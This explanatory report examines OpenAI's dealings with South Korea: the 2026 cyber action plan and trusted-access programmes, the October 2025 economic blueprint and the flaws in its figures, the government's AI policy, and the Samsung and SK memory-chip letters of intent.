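# OpenAI's economic blueprint and cyber action plan for South Korea

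## What OpenAI announced in Seoul on 27 May 2026

The Korea Cyber Action Plan offers vetted South Korean government bodies and companies access to AI models for cybersecurity from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, announced the plan at a press conference in Seoul on 27 May 2026. It added to two efforts from October 2025: an economic blueprint, which advises South Korea on how to build up and use AI, and talks with the Samsung and SK business groups about memory chips and data centres. The talks, usually called Stargate Korea, are the Korean part of Stargate, a programme in which OpenAI and its partners aim to build very large AI data centres and secure the chips for them.

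### The press conference

Kwon spoke to reporters at the JW Marriott hotel in southern Seoul. He was a software engineer and product manager before becoming a lawyer, and he now oversees OpenAI's policy, legal and social impact research teams, according to the speaker biographies in OpenAI's *Future of AI*. He told the reporters that AI had entered a third phase, following a technical breakthrough and then wider access. In this phase, he said, AI becomes part of the core infrastructure of the economy and society, according to Bizhankook's *Why is OpenAI Launching a 'Cyber Defense Cooperation' with South Korea?*

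The cyber plan was new. Financial News' *OpenAI to Provide South Korea With Its Latest AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) reports that it includes demonstrations for officials and access to OpenAI's cyber models, first for public institutions and then for large companies in key industries. Access runs through Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), an OpenAI programme that lets vetted users do security work its models otherwise refuse. Governments and public bodies use a separate track, Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC). Both tracks are part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative. The firmest news on 27 May was that South Korea and Japan had become GTAC's first Asian members, joining after the United States and Canada.

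Joining GTAC did not immediately let South Korea use OpenAI's latest models. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported that the government had "secured access" to them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea* quotes Kwon's more careful statement that OpenAI was "pretty close to finalizing access for Korean government personnel". The technology news site DigitalToday also reported that Korean institutions still had to complete an authorisation process before they could use the tools. Since OpenAI grants the access, Kwon's wording is the better guide to where things stood that day.

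TAC had already been running for companies in South Korea for about six weeks. Kwon mentioned conversations with several large firms but named none of them. The names became public only on 9 September, when OpenAI widened Daybreak to five Korean companies, according to 박 (2026) in the Electronic Times article *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대*.

Much of the rest repeated earlier statements. Asked about Stargate, Kwon said discussions with SK and Samsung were productive and going smoothly, but DigitalToday's report of his answer gives no site, date or sum of money. In September the head of OpenAI's Korean office, Kim Kyunghoon, conceded that the project was taking longer than expected, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려*. Kwon also told reporters that OpenAI could keep customers' data inside South Korea (data residency), but he said the company had offered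 that "for a while now".

The day before the press conference, OpenAI had also signed memorandums with K-water, the state water company, and the Korea Technology Finance Corporation, a public body that supports technology firms. On the day itself, Kwon also presented the cyber plan to more than 130 executives at a company event, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Hosts First Corporate Leadership Event in Korea, Discusses Expanding Enterprise AI*. He told them that companies adopt AI only if they trust it and think it is secure. The cyber plan is therefore part of OpenAI's sales effort as well as its security work.

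### How the plan and the blueprint relate in time

At the press conference, OpenAI presented a new cyber action plan but no new economic blueprint. Its official statement, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI launches Korea cyber action plan with expanded AI security access* (2026), also touched on disaster response, public-sector finance and support for startups, but did not mention a blueprint. The economic blueprint, OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025), is dated 23 October 2025, seven months earlier, and different executives presented it.

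- **1 October 2025.** Samsung and SK join Stargate. President Lee Jae-myung receives the chairmen of both groups and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the presidential office. OpenAI also signs a memorandum with the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), the ministry that handles AI and network security, to look at data centre sites outside the Seoul area. The details come from a statement by OpenAI (2025).
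- **23 October 2025.** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents the blueprint in Seoul. He also meets MSIT's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, to follow up the memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT Discusses AI Data Center*.
- **9 January 2026.** Ryu visits OpenAI's headquarters in California, as DigitalToday reported.
- **29 April 2026.** OpenAI publishes a general cyber plan for the United States and its allies. South Korea has no section of its own in it.
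- **18 May 2026.** Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, demonstrates the company's models to South Korean ministries and agencies.
- **26 May 2026.** Kwon and Ryu meet in Seoul and formalise South Korea's entry into GTAC.
- **27 May 2026.** Kwon announces the Korea Cyber Action Plan.

The last three steps took nine days. Officials from the foreign ministry, the financial regulator and the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, attended Baker's workshop, according to DigitalToday. At the workshop, MSIT asked OpenAI for information about AI security threats. A day later, MSIT still had not decided which body would join the programme. DigitalToday named two candidates on 19 May: the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), a public agency for network security, and the AI Safety Institute, a new body that studies the risks of AI models.

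KISA got the job. For the AI Safety Institute, the ministry instead requested joint research with OpenAI and cooperation on safety evaluations at the meeting on 26 May. According to the ministry's account, carried by DigitalToday, OpenAI agreed only to actively review the request. The institute and OpenAI then signed a memorandum on 17 June (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*).

### Why South Korea matters to an AI company

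An AI processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so a data centre needs large amounts of DRAM, a computer's working memory, and of high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the processor. South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the SK group's chip company, are two of the world's three large DRAM makers. Demand from AI data centres has given their industry an unusually long and strong boom, which KDI's *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), an issue of a South Korean economic policy magazine, calls a supercycle. OpenAI wants to build more data centres than it can easily find chips for, so good relations in Seoul matter to it partly because it needs memory chips.

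Both groups can also offer more than memory chips. SK includes SK Telecom, a telecommunications company that has agreed to explore a data centre with OpenAI. The Samsung companies in the Stargate talks include Samsung SDS, which runs IT systems for businesses, along with a construction company and a shipbuilder. A single group can therefore make the chips, construct the building and operate the equipment inside it. Kwon was referring to this sort of breadth when he called South Korea a "full-stack economy", ranging from semiconductor makers to startups.

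South Koreans also pay for AI. About 17 million of them, roughly a third of the population, used ChatGPT regularly in October 2025, and the country had more subscribers per head than any other. Lehane gave both figures at the briefing covered in Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Presents 'AI Economic Blueprint' for Korea*. In May Kwon said the country was in the world's top ten for weekly users, business customers and paid subscriptions. OpenAI chose which of its own numbers to publish, but they all suggest that the market is very large for the country's size.

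The South Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. This goal heads its official action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which covers twelve fields from computing infrastructure to defence. Foreign companies have learned to appeal to this goal. OpenAI used the top-three phrase in its statement of 1 October 2025 and again in the blueprint, where it called the goal credible. President Lee has since recast the aim, pledging in San Francisco in July 2026 to make South Korea an "irreplaceable" part of the global AI supply chain, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*.

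The same ambition makes South Korea a difficult customer for OpenAI. South Korea's action plan includes securing AI models for the country, and many in Seoul want sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computers a country controls itself. OpenAI sells access to its frontier models (those among the most capable available at a given time) but keeps control of them. Its blueprint addresses this conflict by recommending that South Korea pursue sovereign AI and use frontier models at the same time, which OpenAI calls a dual-track strategy.

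How binding these partnerships are depends on what the parties signed. A contract obliges them to deliver or pay, and a court can enforce it. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of intent that usually creates no duty to buy or build, and a letter of intent is similar. Press reports do not always distinguish between these documents. Asia Business Daily wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had signed memory chip supply agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, but Samsung (2025) announced a letter of intent. OpenAI described its data centre plans that month with the verbs "explore", "evaluate" and "assess". The evidence suggests that the October announcements were plans the parties could still change or drop.

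### Why access to cyber models had become urgent

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change that removes it. Finding vulnerabilities used to require scarce and expensive experts, but by the spring of 2026 AI models could do much of this work. This ability is dual-use because defenders can patch the flaws they learn of, while attackers can use the same flaws to break into any system that has not yet installed the patch. It therefore matters a great deal who gets a capable model first.

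The model that caused the alarm was Claude Mythos Preview, made by OpenAI's American rival Anthropic. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that a number of these had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gives a limited group of organisations access to the model for cyber defence. At the end of May the group had 52 members, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. None were from South Korea, whose government had asked to join but had made no progress.

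South Korea was in an uncomfortable position. Its officials knew that a model could find security holes in the software used by the country's large banks, chip plants and telecom networks, but they could not use the model to check that software themselves. Several hacking incidents in 2025 had already made data protection a sensitive subject when Lehane presented the blueprint.

OpenAI had been moving towards the same market in a different way. It launched TAC in February 2026 and on 14 April added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to be more permissive with defensive security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) interpreted the new model as OpenAI's response to Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its general plan. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against limiting such models to a very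 small number of approved partners. It does not name Anthropic, but most readers in the industry would have recognised the company as the target.

OpenAI expects that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available around the world whatever a few American companies decide, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. Criminals can also do real harm with models much weaker than the best ones. If both points hold, a company that withholds its best model delays defenders more than attackers, and it makes sense to equip as many trusted defenders as possible while the lead lasts. OpenAI would still restrict access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models. It promises to extend access over time to "trusted democratic allies and partners", and South Korea became a test of that promise within a month.

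Kwon made the same case in Seoul, where he predicted that cyber capabilities would be far more widespread a year later. He also said OpenAI could admit more users than Anthropic because it had the computing capacity to serve them. But every additional user of a dual-use model is another account that someone could steal or misuse, so the safety of wide access depends on how well users are vetted. Finding vulnerabilities faster also helps little where organisations are slow to install patches, and OpenAI itself lists inconsistent patching as a long-standing weakness of digital systems. The company also has a commercial interest in wide access, since it charges TAC and GTAC members for usage.

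On the day OpenAI announced its offer, an MSIT representative told Asia Business Daily that the government was still seeking a place in Anthropic's Project Glasswing because of the threat from Mythos, and would also seek to cooperate with other AI companies.

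## The economic blueprint of October 2025

The blueprint is 27 pages of policy advice for the South Korean government. In it, OpenAI argues that AI can lift an economy now growing at only about 2% a year, and that the gains depend on how soon Korean companies, hospitals and schools start using frontier models. The company names four obstacles and recommends ways to remove them. OpenAI had published a companion paper, *AI in Japan* (2025), the day before.

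### The growth forecast

OpenAI begins its case for moving quickly by citing a forecast from the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, that AI could raise total factor productivity by 3.2%. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. OpenAI adds that this increase could "boost GDP growth by 12.6% at most". The wording suggests a change in the growth rate, which would take growth of 2% a year to 14.6% if the increase is in percentage points, or to about 2.25% if it is relative.

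*Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), instead presents both figures as increases in the level of productivity and output. Four of the six economists who wrote it work at the Bank of Korea. In their model, an occupation is a collection of tasks, and AI can take over some tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, or raise productivity across all jobs. AI replaces some labour in every scenario they ran, and the scenarios differ in which other effects they add.

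| Scenario | What AI does besides replacing some labour | Productivity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people with the work they keep | +1.1% | +8.4% |
| 2 | Raises productivity across all jobs | +2.1% | +4.2% |
| 3 | Both | +3.2% | +12.6% |

OpenAI quotes only scenario 3, whose figures are the sums of those in the other two. The lowest productivity gain is 1.1%, in scenario 1. The lowest output gain, in scenario 2, is 4.2%, a third of the figure in the blueprint. It is also misleading to present the output gain as a simple result of the productivity gain, because productivity rises about half as much in scenario 1 as in scenario 2, while output rises twice as much.

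Chang and colleagues call the timing of these gains uncertain. They compare them with the effect of an ageing population, which by itself would cut output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. Spread over those 27 years, a gain of 12.6% is a little over 0.4% a year, and a gain of 4.2% is about 0.15%. In the best scenario, AI would offset most of the loss from ageing. The paper also collects other economists' forecasts for the United States, which range from about 0.5% to 9.2% of extra productivity over a decade.

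The blueprint also leaves out the economists' findings on the risk to jobs. Chang and colleagues estimate that about half of South Korean jobs are highly exposed to AI, and that AI is more likely to replace workers than to help them in 27% of jobs, many of them clerical. They therefore recommend wider unemployment insurance and a more flexible labour market. OpenAI uses their highest growth figure but makes no recommendation for workers who lose their jobs.

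Company data offer weaker support for productivity gains than the forecast does. Chang and colleagues examined a survey of Korean firms from 2017 to 2022, when the share using AI rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. After allowing for size, age and industry, they found that AI users were more profitable but not significantly more productive. Productivity gains appeared only in larger, older firms. Nam, another Bank of Korea economist, found no significant effect on productivity up to five years after a firm adopted AI. A possible reason is that adopters' initial increase in research spending and expansion into new lines of business faded within two or three years.

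The survey ends in the year ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little evidence about the tools OpenAI sells. Later Bank of Korea research covers them. In June 2026, three of the bank's researchers found that AI cut working time by 3.9%, or 1.5 hours a week, without raising output, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*. One of the three, Samil Oh, had also worked on the IMF paper. If workers had used all the saved time for production, productivity would have risen by about one percentage point over the period studied, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*. That would have been a noticeable addition to South Korea's GDP growth, which totaled 3.9% between late 2022 and mid-2025.

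The gain may still come. A column in Money Today (2026) describes a "productivity J-curve", in which output per worker stagnates or falls while companies adjust to a new technology, then rises. It also suggests that statisticians may miss part of the benefit. For example, someone who translates a document with AI instead of paying a translator is better off, but GDP no longer includes the translator's fee. Either explanation would fit the Bank of Korea's findings, but neither is a reason to expect a 12.6% gain in South Korea soon.

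### Factories, hospitals and schools

OpenAI takes its three fields, export manufacturing, health care and education, from the government's agenda. The economic argument is mostly about exports, which make up almost half of GDP and which the government wants to reach $1 trillion. The success stories come from foreign companies. Toyota and Honda use language models to cut supply-chain costs by 15% to 20%, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has sped up the preparation of chip patterns by as much as 40 times. The TSMC figure comes from a brief by the chip designer Nvidia about its own lithography software, which has little to do with the models OpenAI sells.

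The blueprint's forecast for smart factories contains an error. A table shows the "AI smart factory market" growing by 15% a year, from $154.9 billion to $726.4 billion by 2030. The paragraph below it gives the same dollar amounts but a growth rate of 10%. Both rates are too low, because the market would have to grow by about 36% a year to reach $726.4 billion in five years.

OpenAI's footnote leads to Grand View Research's *Smart Factory Market Size & Share, Industry Report, 2030*, in which the market grows from $154.89 billion in 2024 to $272.64 billion in 2030, at 10% a year. These figures are consistent with one another. The blueprint's end point is 2.7 times the report's figure. Its digits, 7264, are the last four of 27264, so someone probably dropped the first digit and misplaced the decimal point. The blueprint's 15% does not appear on Grand View Research's page. OpenAI also labels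 the whole smart-factory market as AI, although Grand View Research's figures include sensors, industrial robots and ordinary control systems. At the correct rate, the market less than doubles in six years, which is much weaker support for the urgency of the blueprint.

In a smaller slip, OpenAI uses two different exchange rates for the won. It converts the 150 trillion won that the government and private investors have pledged for AI into "over USD 115 billion". Ten pages later, it converts a medical project's budget at a rate that would make the pledge about $102 billion.

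The health-care figures are more consistent. OpenAI expects the Korean market for medical AI to grow from $377 million in 2023 to $6.67 billion in 2030, which matches its stated growth rate of 50.8% a year. The need is clear, since the population is ageing and Koreans visit clinics three times as often as the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As evidence that AI helps, OpenAI cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT was about 72% accurate on 36 written cases, and a study at Penda Health, a provider in Kenya, where clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The Kenyan study is closer to daily practice than the written cases, but OpenAI was a partner in the project and published the results itself. OpenAI gives no measured results for the Korean projects it describes, such as software at Asan Medical Center that writes up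 conversations between staff and patients.

OpenAI's case for AI in education begins with unequal spending on private lessons. High school students in Seoul who take such lessons spend nearly twice as much on them as students in rural areas do, and AI tutors could give rural students some of the same help. OpenAI's main example is California State University, which is giving ChatGPT Edu to 460,000 students. According to the blueprint, this rollout proved its value within two years of launch, but the announcement cited in the footnote dates from February 2025, eight months before the blueprint.

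South Korea had already tried AI digital textbooks in its classrooms, but the government later demoted them to supplementary material. OpenAI cites low uptake and policy changes as causes. Its remedies mainly address the policy changes, through long-term principles and a national learning platform that would survive a change of government. News reports in the blueprint's footnotes suggest that the product was also a problem. One has a headline about average daily log-in rates below 10% at most schools, and another uses the words "insufficient effect" in reporting a survey of 27,000 people.

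### Four obstacles and 24 recommendations

OpenAI first addresses the obstacle of slow action. It wants the government to expand data centres, digitise non-sensitive public data, and train teachers. The next obstacle is unequal access, because large companies can build their own AI systems while small firms and rural areas lack the money, staff and computers. To address this, OpenAI mainly proposes incentives for small firms to adopt AI, pilot projects in public hospitals, and subsidies for rural schools.

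A third obstacle is incompatible data. Ministries, hospitals and companies keep records in different formats, and it is often unclear who may share them. OpenAI recommends a common platform for each sector and clearer rules on consent and on pseudonymised data (records with the names replaced). It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new services under supervision while some rules are relaxed.

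The last obstacle is inconsistent rules. OpenAI says that data protection requirements are scattered across several laws and that priorities shift with each government. MLex's *Consistency in AI guidelines, policies critical for South Korea, OpenAI says* (2025), a neutral summary published the same day as the blueprint, put this complaint in its headline. OpenAI's proposed remedies include internationally aligned definitions and an independent, bipartisan committee to certify AI tools for classrooms.

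Much of the blueprint is ordinary policy advice, and 18 of its 24 recommendations do not mention frontier AI. Several of the other six would create business for the few companies that offer frontier AI.

| Obstacle | Advice any consultant might give | Advice that favours frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Slow action | Health-care consortia; a national plan for AI in schools | "Enterprise version of frontier AI" as affordable computing; teacher training in the latest frontier AI |
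| Unequal access | Better networks and hardware for rural schools; AI learning spaces in libraries | Agreements between local governments and frontier AI providers; frontier model training for medical staff |
| Data that do not fit together | Common data formats; clearer rules on consent | None directly |
| Inconsistent rules | Clear definitions; certification of classroom tools | On-site training for companies in frontier AI |

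OpenAI advises the central government to encourage local governments to sign memorandums with "frontier AI model providers" on the use of AI in education. Even if it creates no duty to buy, a memorandum puts a supplier in contact with many schools before any competition for a contract. The blueprint also gives the "enterprise version of frontier AI" as an example of affordable access to high-performance computing. A subscription to a finished AI service differs from computing capacity, because a Korean developer can train a model on rented processors but not with an office subscription to ChatGPT.

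Some of the blueprint's neutral wording may also favour OpenAI in practice. It calls for plans that guide small firms towards "widely used AI tools", a description that fits ChatGPT in South Korea. The advice on open data has a commercial side too, because OpenAI expects wider access to public data to make cooperation with frontier AI companies easier.

The advice can still be sound, since a parts supplier with 30 employees will not train its own model, and buying access to an existing one is probably its cheapest way to start. However, Chang and colleagues found productivity gains only in large, mature firms, and Nam's results suggest that adoption does little unless a company keeps investing in other changes. Small firms may therefore benefit less from incentives to adopt a tool than from help reorganising work around it. The blueprint offers some of that help through training and advice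 hubs, but no money for reorganisation.

### The dual-track strategy

The recommendations lead up to OpenAI's dual-track strategy, in which South Korea would continue to develop its own models, data systems and supply of processors while also working with frontier AI companies, in a few fields at first and in more over time. These partnerships would exclude areas integral to national security. OpenAI suggests starting with an assistant that helps small firms with tax and export paperwork. It also suggests tools for clinical records, and software for lesson preparation and basic tutoring.

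OpenAI claims that the two tracks strengthen each other through spillovers of skills from the foreign partner to Korean organisations. A hospital or ministry that works with a frontier AI company would learn to test a system before release, introduce it in stages, monitor it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Korean developers could later apply the same practices to domestic models. This would address a real weakness if OpenAI is right that South Korea's large models do well in research but have seen little use in public services and industry.

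The blueprint offers little support for this claim. It takes those working habits from OpenAI's own guide for developers, which Korean engineers could read without any partnership. OpenAI also promises spillovers in four areas, but the paper has no section on the fourth, cost management. The blueprint contains no case of a country whose own models improved because its companies had adopted foreign ones. Its foreign examples are July 2025 agreements with the British government and the Singapore Tourism Board, which were three months old and had no results to report. OpenAI writes that advice from a British science council "led to" the agreement in London, but its footnote dates that advice to August, a month after the signing.

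OpenAI's own premise can also be used to argue the opposite. The blueprint stresses that developers need experience of real use before a model can succeed outside the laboratory. Paperwork for small firms, hospital records and school tutoring would provide much of that experience, since they involve many users and relatively low stakes. If a foreign company takes over this work first, Korean developers lose some of the customers they could have learned from. OpenAI's spillovers might outweigh this loss if Korean staff ran the systems themselves and could later replace the foreign model with a domestic one, but under an ordinary subscription, most of the operating knowledge would stay with the supplier.

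OpenAI tells the government to draw up a roadmap that limits "the risks associated with overdependence or strategic vulnerabilities". This warning takes up part of one sentence, and none of the 24 recommendations addresses it. OpenAI does not discuss what would happen if a supplier raised its prices, withdrew a model or had to obey a US export restriction. A government worried about these risks could require a second supplier for important services, or contracts that let it switch suppliers and take its data with it. Both measures would make OpenAI easier to replace, which may be why the blueprint does not propose them.

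The blueprint's conclusion says South Korea could eventually sell other countries an "AI nation package" of technology, financing and policy support, much as it already exports nuclear power plants and smart cities. The blueprint names no buyer or price and does not specify whose model the package would include. South Korea would compete with OpenAI abroad if the model were Korean, but if it were OpenAI's, Korean companies would be building and financing the foreign sales of an American product. OpenAI's web summary of the blueprint describes the package in almost the same words and does not specify the model either.

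### The government's plan and the AI Basic Act

Four months after the blueprint, the government published its own plan. In it, the presidential National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) set out 99 tasks and 326 recommendations for ministries. Most have deadlines, 266 of them in 2026. The blueprint gives some of the same advice but sets no deadlines and rarely names a ministry.

OpenAI and the committee agree most closely on data. The committee counts about 200 separate data platforms, with weak standards and outdated contents, and finds the rules scattered across several laws and supervisory bodies. It wants the science ministry, MSIT, to open a single national data platform by the end of 2026 and to draft a law requiring other ministries to connect to it. OpenAI had identified nearly the same problems but recommended a platform for each sector.

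The two also overlap on small firms and data centres. The committee plans vouchers for small manufacturers, which struggle to obtain computing power. It also asks for energy-related incentives by mid-2026 for foreign companies that invest in data centres outside the Seoul area. This suits OpenAI, which had signed a memorandum with MSIT on such sites. The strategy for exporting a "Korean full-stack AI", built on the country's strengths in manufacturing, culture and medicine, resembles the AI nation package, but it specifies that the AI would be Korean, which OpenAI had left open.

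The main difference is over who should own the technology. 국가인공지능전략위원회 wants South Korea to develop its own world-class general-purpose model. The state is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced processors by the end of 2028 to train such models, and to buy Korean-made AI chips in stages until 2030. The committee's summary includes international cooperation but does not list adopting foreign frontier models as a goal. In effect, the government has planned OpenAI's first track in detail and left the second largely to companies and individual ministries.

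The committee asks MSIT to build a Korean language model for analysing cyber threats, so that South Korea does not depend on global technology companies' models and sensitive information about attacks stays in the country. This fits the blueprint's rule that partnerships should avoid areas integral to national security. Three months later, MSIT joined OpenAI's access programme for government cyber defenders. The ministry can pursue both, and a Korean model would take time to build. But OpenAI's first major agreement with the government after the blueprint was in a field close to the one the blueprint had reserved for South Korea's own technology.

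The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the general law behind these policies, in December 2024. It took effect in January 2026, three months after the blueprint and before the action plan. As enacted, it requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and it places further duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care. The hospital tools that OpenAI proposes could therefore face stricter duties than its assistant for tax paperwork. In the blueprint, OpenAI argued that the Act's effect on industry would depend on how clear the detailed guidelines were. It did not ask for repeal or delay.

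The system of chief AI officers in ministries now also operates under the Act. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) has proposed further reforms, mainly to the rules on training data, that go beyond what OpenAI requested. The blueprint discusses consent and pseudonymised records but does not mention copyright. The committee wants developers to be able to use original personal data and copyrighted works without legal uncertainty. The state would support markets for licences where they exist. Elsewhere, developers could use a work first and pay later, unless the owner had opted out.

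It is hard to show that OpenAI influenced any of this. The committee settled the direction of its plan and the twelve fields on 8 September 2025, 45 days before the blueprint. It then held about 100 meetings and finished a draft in November, so the blueprint came out while officials were still writing. Lehane's meeting with Vice Minister Ryu on the day of publication covered data centres and industrial cooperation, according to Asia Business Daily. The energy incentives for foreign data centres are the measure most likely to reflect what OpenAI wanted. Even these can be explained without OpenAI, because the government already wanted to spread investment beyond Seoul, and Amazon was already planning a data centre with SK in the southeastern city of Ulsan.

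The government's influence on OpenAI's blueprint is easier to document than the reverse. OpenAI built its chapters around the government's export target and its welfare and education goals. It also cites the ministry's September announcement of the coming action plan and writes that the government's approach "reflects our proposed dual-track strategy", although the government had announced that approach more than six weeks before OpenAI published its proposal.

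## The memory chip agreement with Samsung and SK hynix

On 1 October 2025, three weeks before it published the blueprint, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK for the supply of memory chips. The companies estimated that OpenAI would need up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40% of global production capacity at the time. By early November 2026, after a year of shortages and steep price rises, neither Korean company had announced a firm order from OpenAI.

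### Why AI computers need so much memory

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. The processor writes a reply one short piece of text at a time, and for each piece it has to read a large part of the parameters from memory. If a model has 500 billion parameters of one byte each, and the processor needs all of them, memory that delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second takes a tenth of a second to supply them, however fast the processor can calculate. Operators reduce the effect of this limit by using each reading to handle many users' requests.

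Each request also needs its own memory, because the processor stores intermediate results for the text so far instead of calculating them again. These results accumulate as a conversation gets longer, and an AI agent that works for hours builds up a great many. TrendForce (2025), the news service of a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that competition in AI was moving from computing power to memory capacity and the cost of running models.

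In ordinary servers, DRAM sits on separate modules, and a fairly narrow connection to the processor limits how much data it can transfer per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) transfers far more because its chips are stacked and connected vertically, with a short, wide link to the processor. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that both kinds of memory come from the same production lines, so a chipmaker that produces more HBM has less capacity for the DRAM used in PCs and ordinary servers.

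Chipmakers measure a plant's capacity in wafer starts, the number of silicon discs, now usually 300 millimetres across, that enter production. Wafer starts do not measure memory output, which also depends on the type of chip and how many chips are defective. A gigabyte of HBM takes up four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to TrendForce. By that ratio, 900,000 wafers of HBM would hold about as much data as 225,000 wafers of standard DRAM.

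### What the companies signed

Altman and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, signed a letter of intent for HBM at the group's headquarters in Seoul (SK Group, 2025). Samsung signed its letter, which also covers data centres, at a separate ceremony attended by the heads of Samsung Electronics and three sister companies. Neither letter is a purchase contract. SK Group said that further discussions would settle "specific supply volumes and arrangements", and none of the companies' statements includes a price, a delivery schedule or a penalty for backing out.

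The companies also disagree about what the figure of 900,000 wafers represents. OpenAI called it a production target that Samsung and SK hynix planned to reach together. Samsung called it a projection of OpenAI's demand and said it would "contribute" towards meeting it. SK Group applied the figure to HBM alone and said SK hynix would set up a production system capable of meeting it. SK Group also noted that the figure was more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity.

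SK Group's version was far beyond SK hynix's capacity at the time. The company could make about 160,000 HBM wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025), so it would have needed more than five times its existing HBM capacity. HBM made up around 30% of its DRAM production that year, as TrendForce reported from the Korean business outlet The Bell. These figures imply a total of roughly 530,000 DRAM wafers a month, so SK hynix could not have supplied OpenAI alone even if it had dropped every other customer. The 900,000-wafer figure makes more sense as a total for both companies and several kinds of memory. According to Korean press reports, Samsung was expected to supply graphics memory and low-power DRAM as well as HBM.

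Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* gave 2029 as the date for reaching 900,000 wafers, but the companies' statements give no date. The form of delivery was also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Korean companies would deliver whole wafers instead of finished chips. Another company would then have to cut up the wafers and assemble the memory, but nobody had said which one.

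### The target as a share of world capacity

The 40% comes from a capacity estimate by TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, which Tom's Hardware used for its calculation. The world's plants could start 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected 8.7% growth in 2025:

2.07 million × 1.087 = 2.25 million wafers a month

900,000 ÷ 2.25 million = 40%

Other estimates of capacity imply different shares. Rißka, in *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, cites an analyst who puts the capacity of the four largest DRAM makers at about 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026 and as much as 4.8 million by the end of 2030. In February 2026, SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expected world DRAM capacity to reach only about 2 million wafers a month by 2030, according to SemiWiki (2026). SEMI (2026) puts capacity for all types of memory, including the flash chips that store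 files, at 4.1 million wafers a month.

| Capacity | Wafers a month | OpenAI's target as a share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, 2025 | 2.25 million | 40% | Tom's Hardware |
| DRAM of the four largest makers, end of 2026 | 2.0 million | 45% | Rißka |
| All memory including flash, 2026 | 4.1 million | 22% | SEMI |
| All DRAM, 2030 (low forecast) | 2.0 million | 45% | SemiWiki |
| DRAM of the four largest makers, end of 2030 (high forecast) | 4.8 million | 19% | Rißka |

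The two forecasts for 2030 differ widely, partly because SEMI made its forecast before the Korean companies announced new plants in the summer. The higher forecast is also a theoretical maximum that does not account for losses from defective chips.

On any of these estimates, the target was very large for a single customer. In December 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times forecast that all AI uses combined would take up nearly 20% of the world's DRAM output in 2026, after allowing for the extra capacity that HBM needs. OpenAI's target alone was about twice that. Samsung and SK hynix together had about 71% of DRAM revenue in mid-2025, and if their share of wafers was similar, the target would have taken more than half of their DRAM output. They could come close to meeting it only by building new plants or turning other customers away.

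### Shortage and rising prices

New plants take years to build, and memory makers need four or five years to double their capacity, according to Rißka, who expected the first substantial additions in 2028 at the earliest. In SEMI's figures, the world's monthly capacity for all types of memory rises by 100,000 wafers between 2026 and 2027, a ninth of OpenAI's target.

Demand grew much faster, and prices rose with it. DRAM makers took in $154.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 59.5% from the quarter before, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Samsung had 39.4% of that revenue and SK hynix 24.9%. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter, a slower increase than before. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies'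 capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

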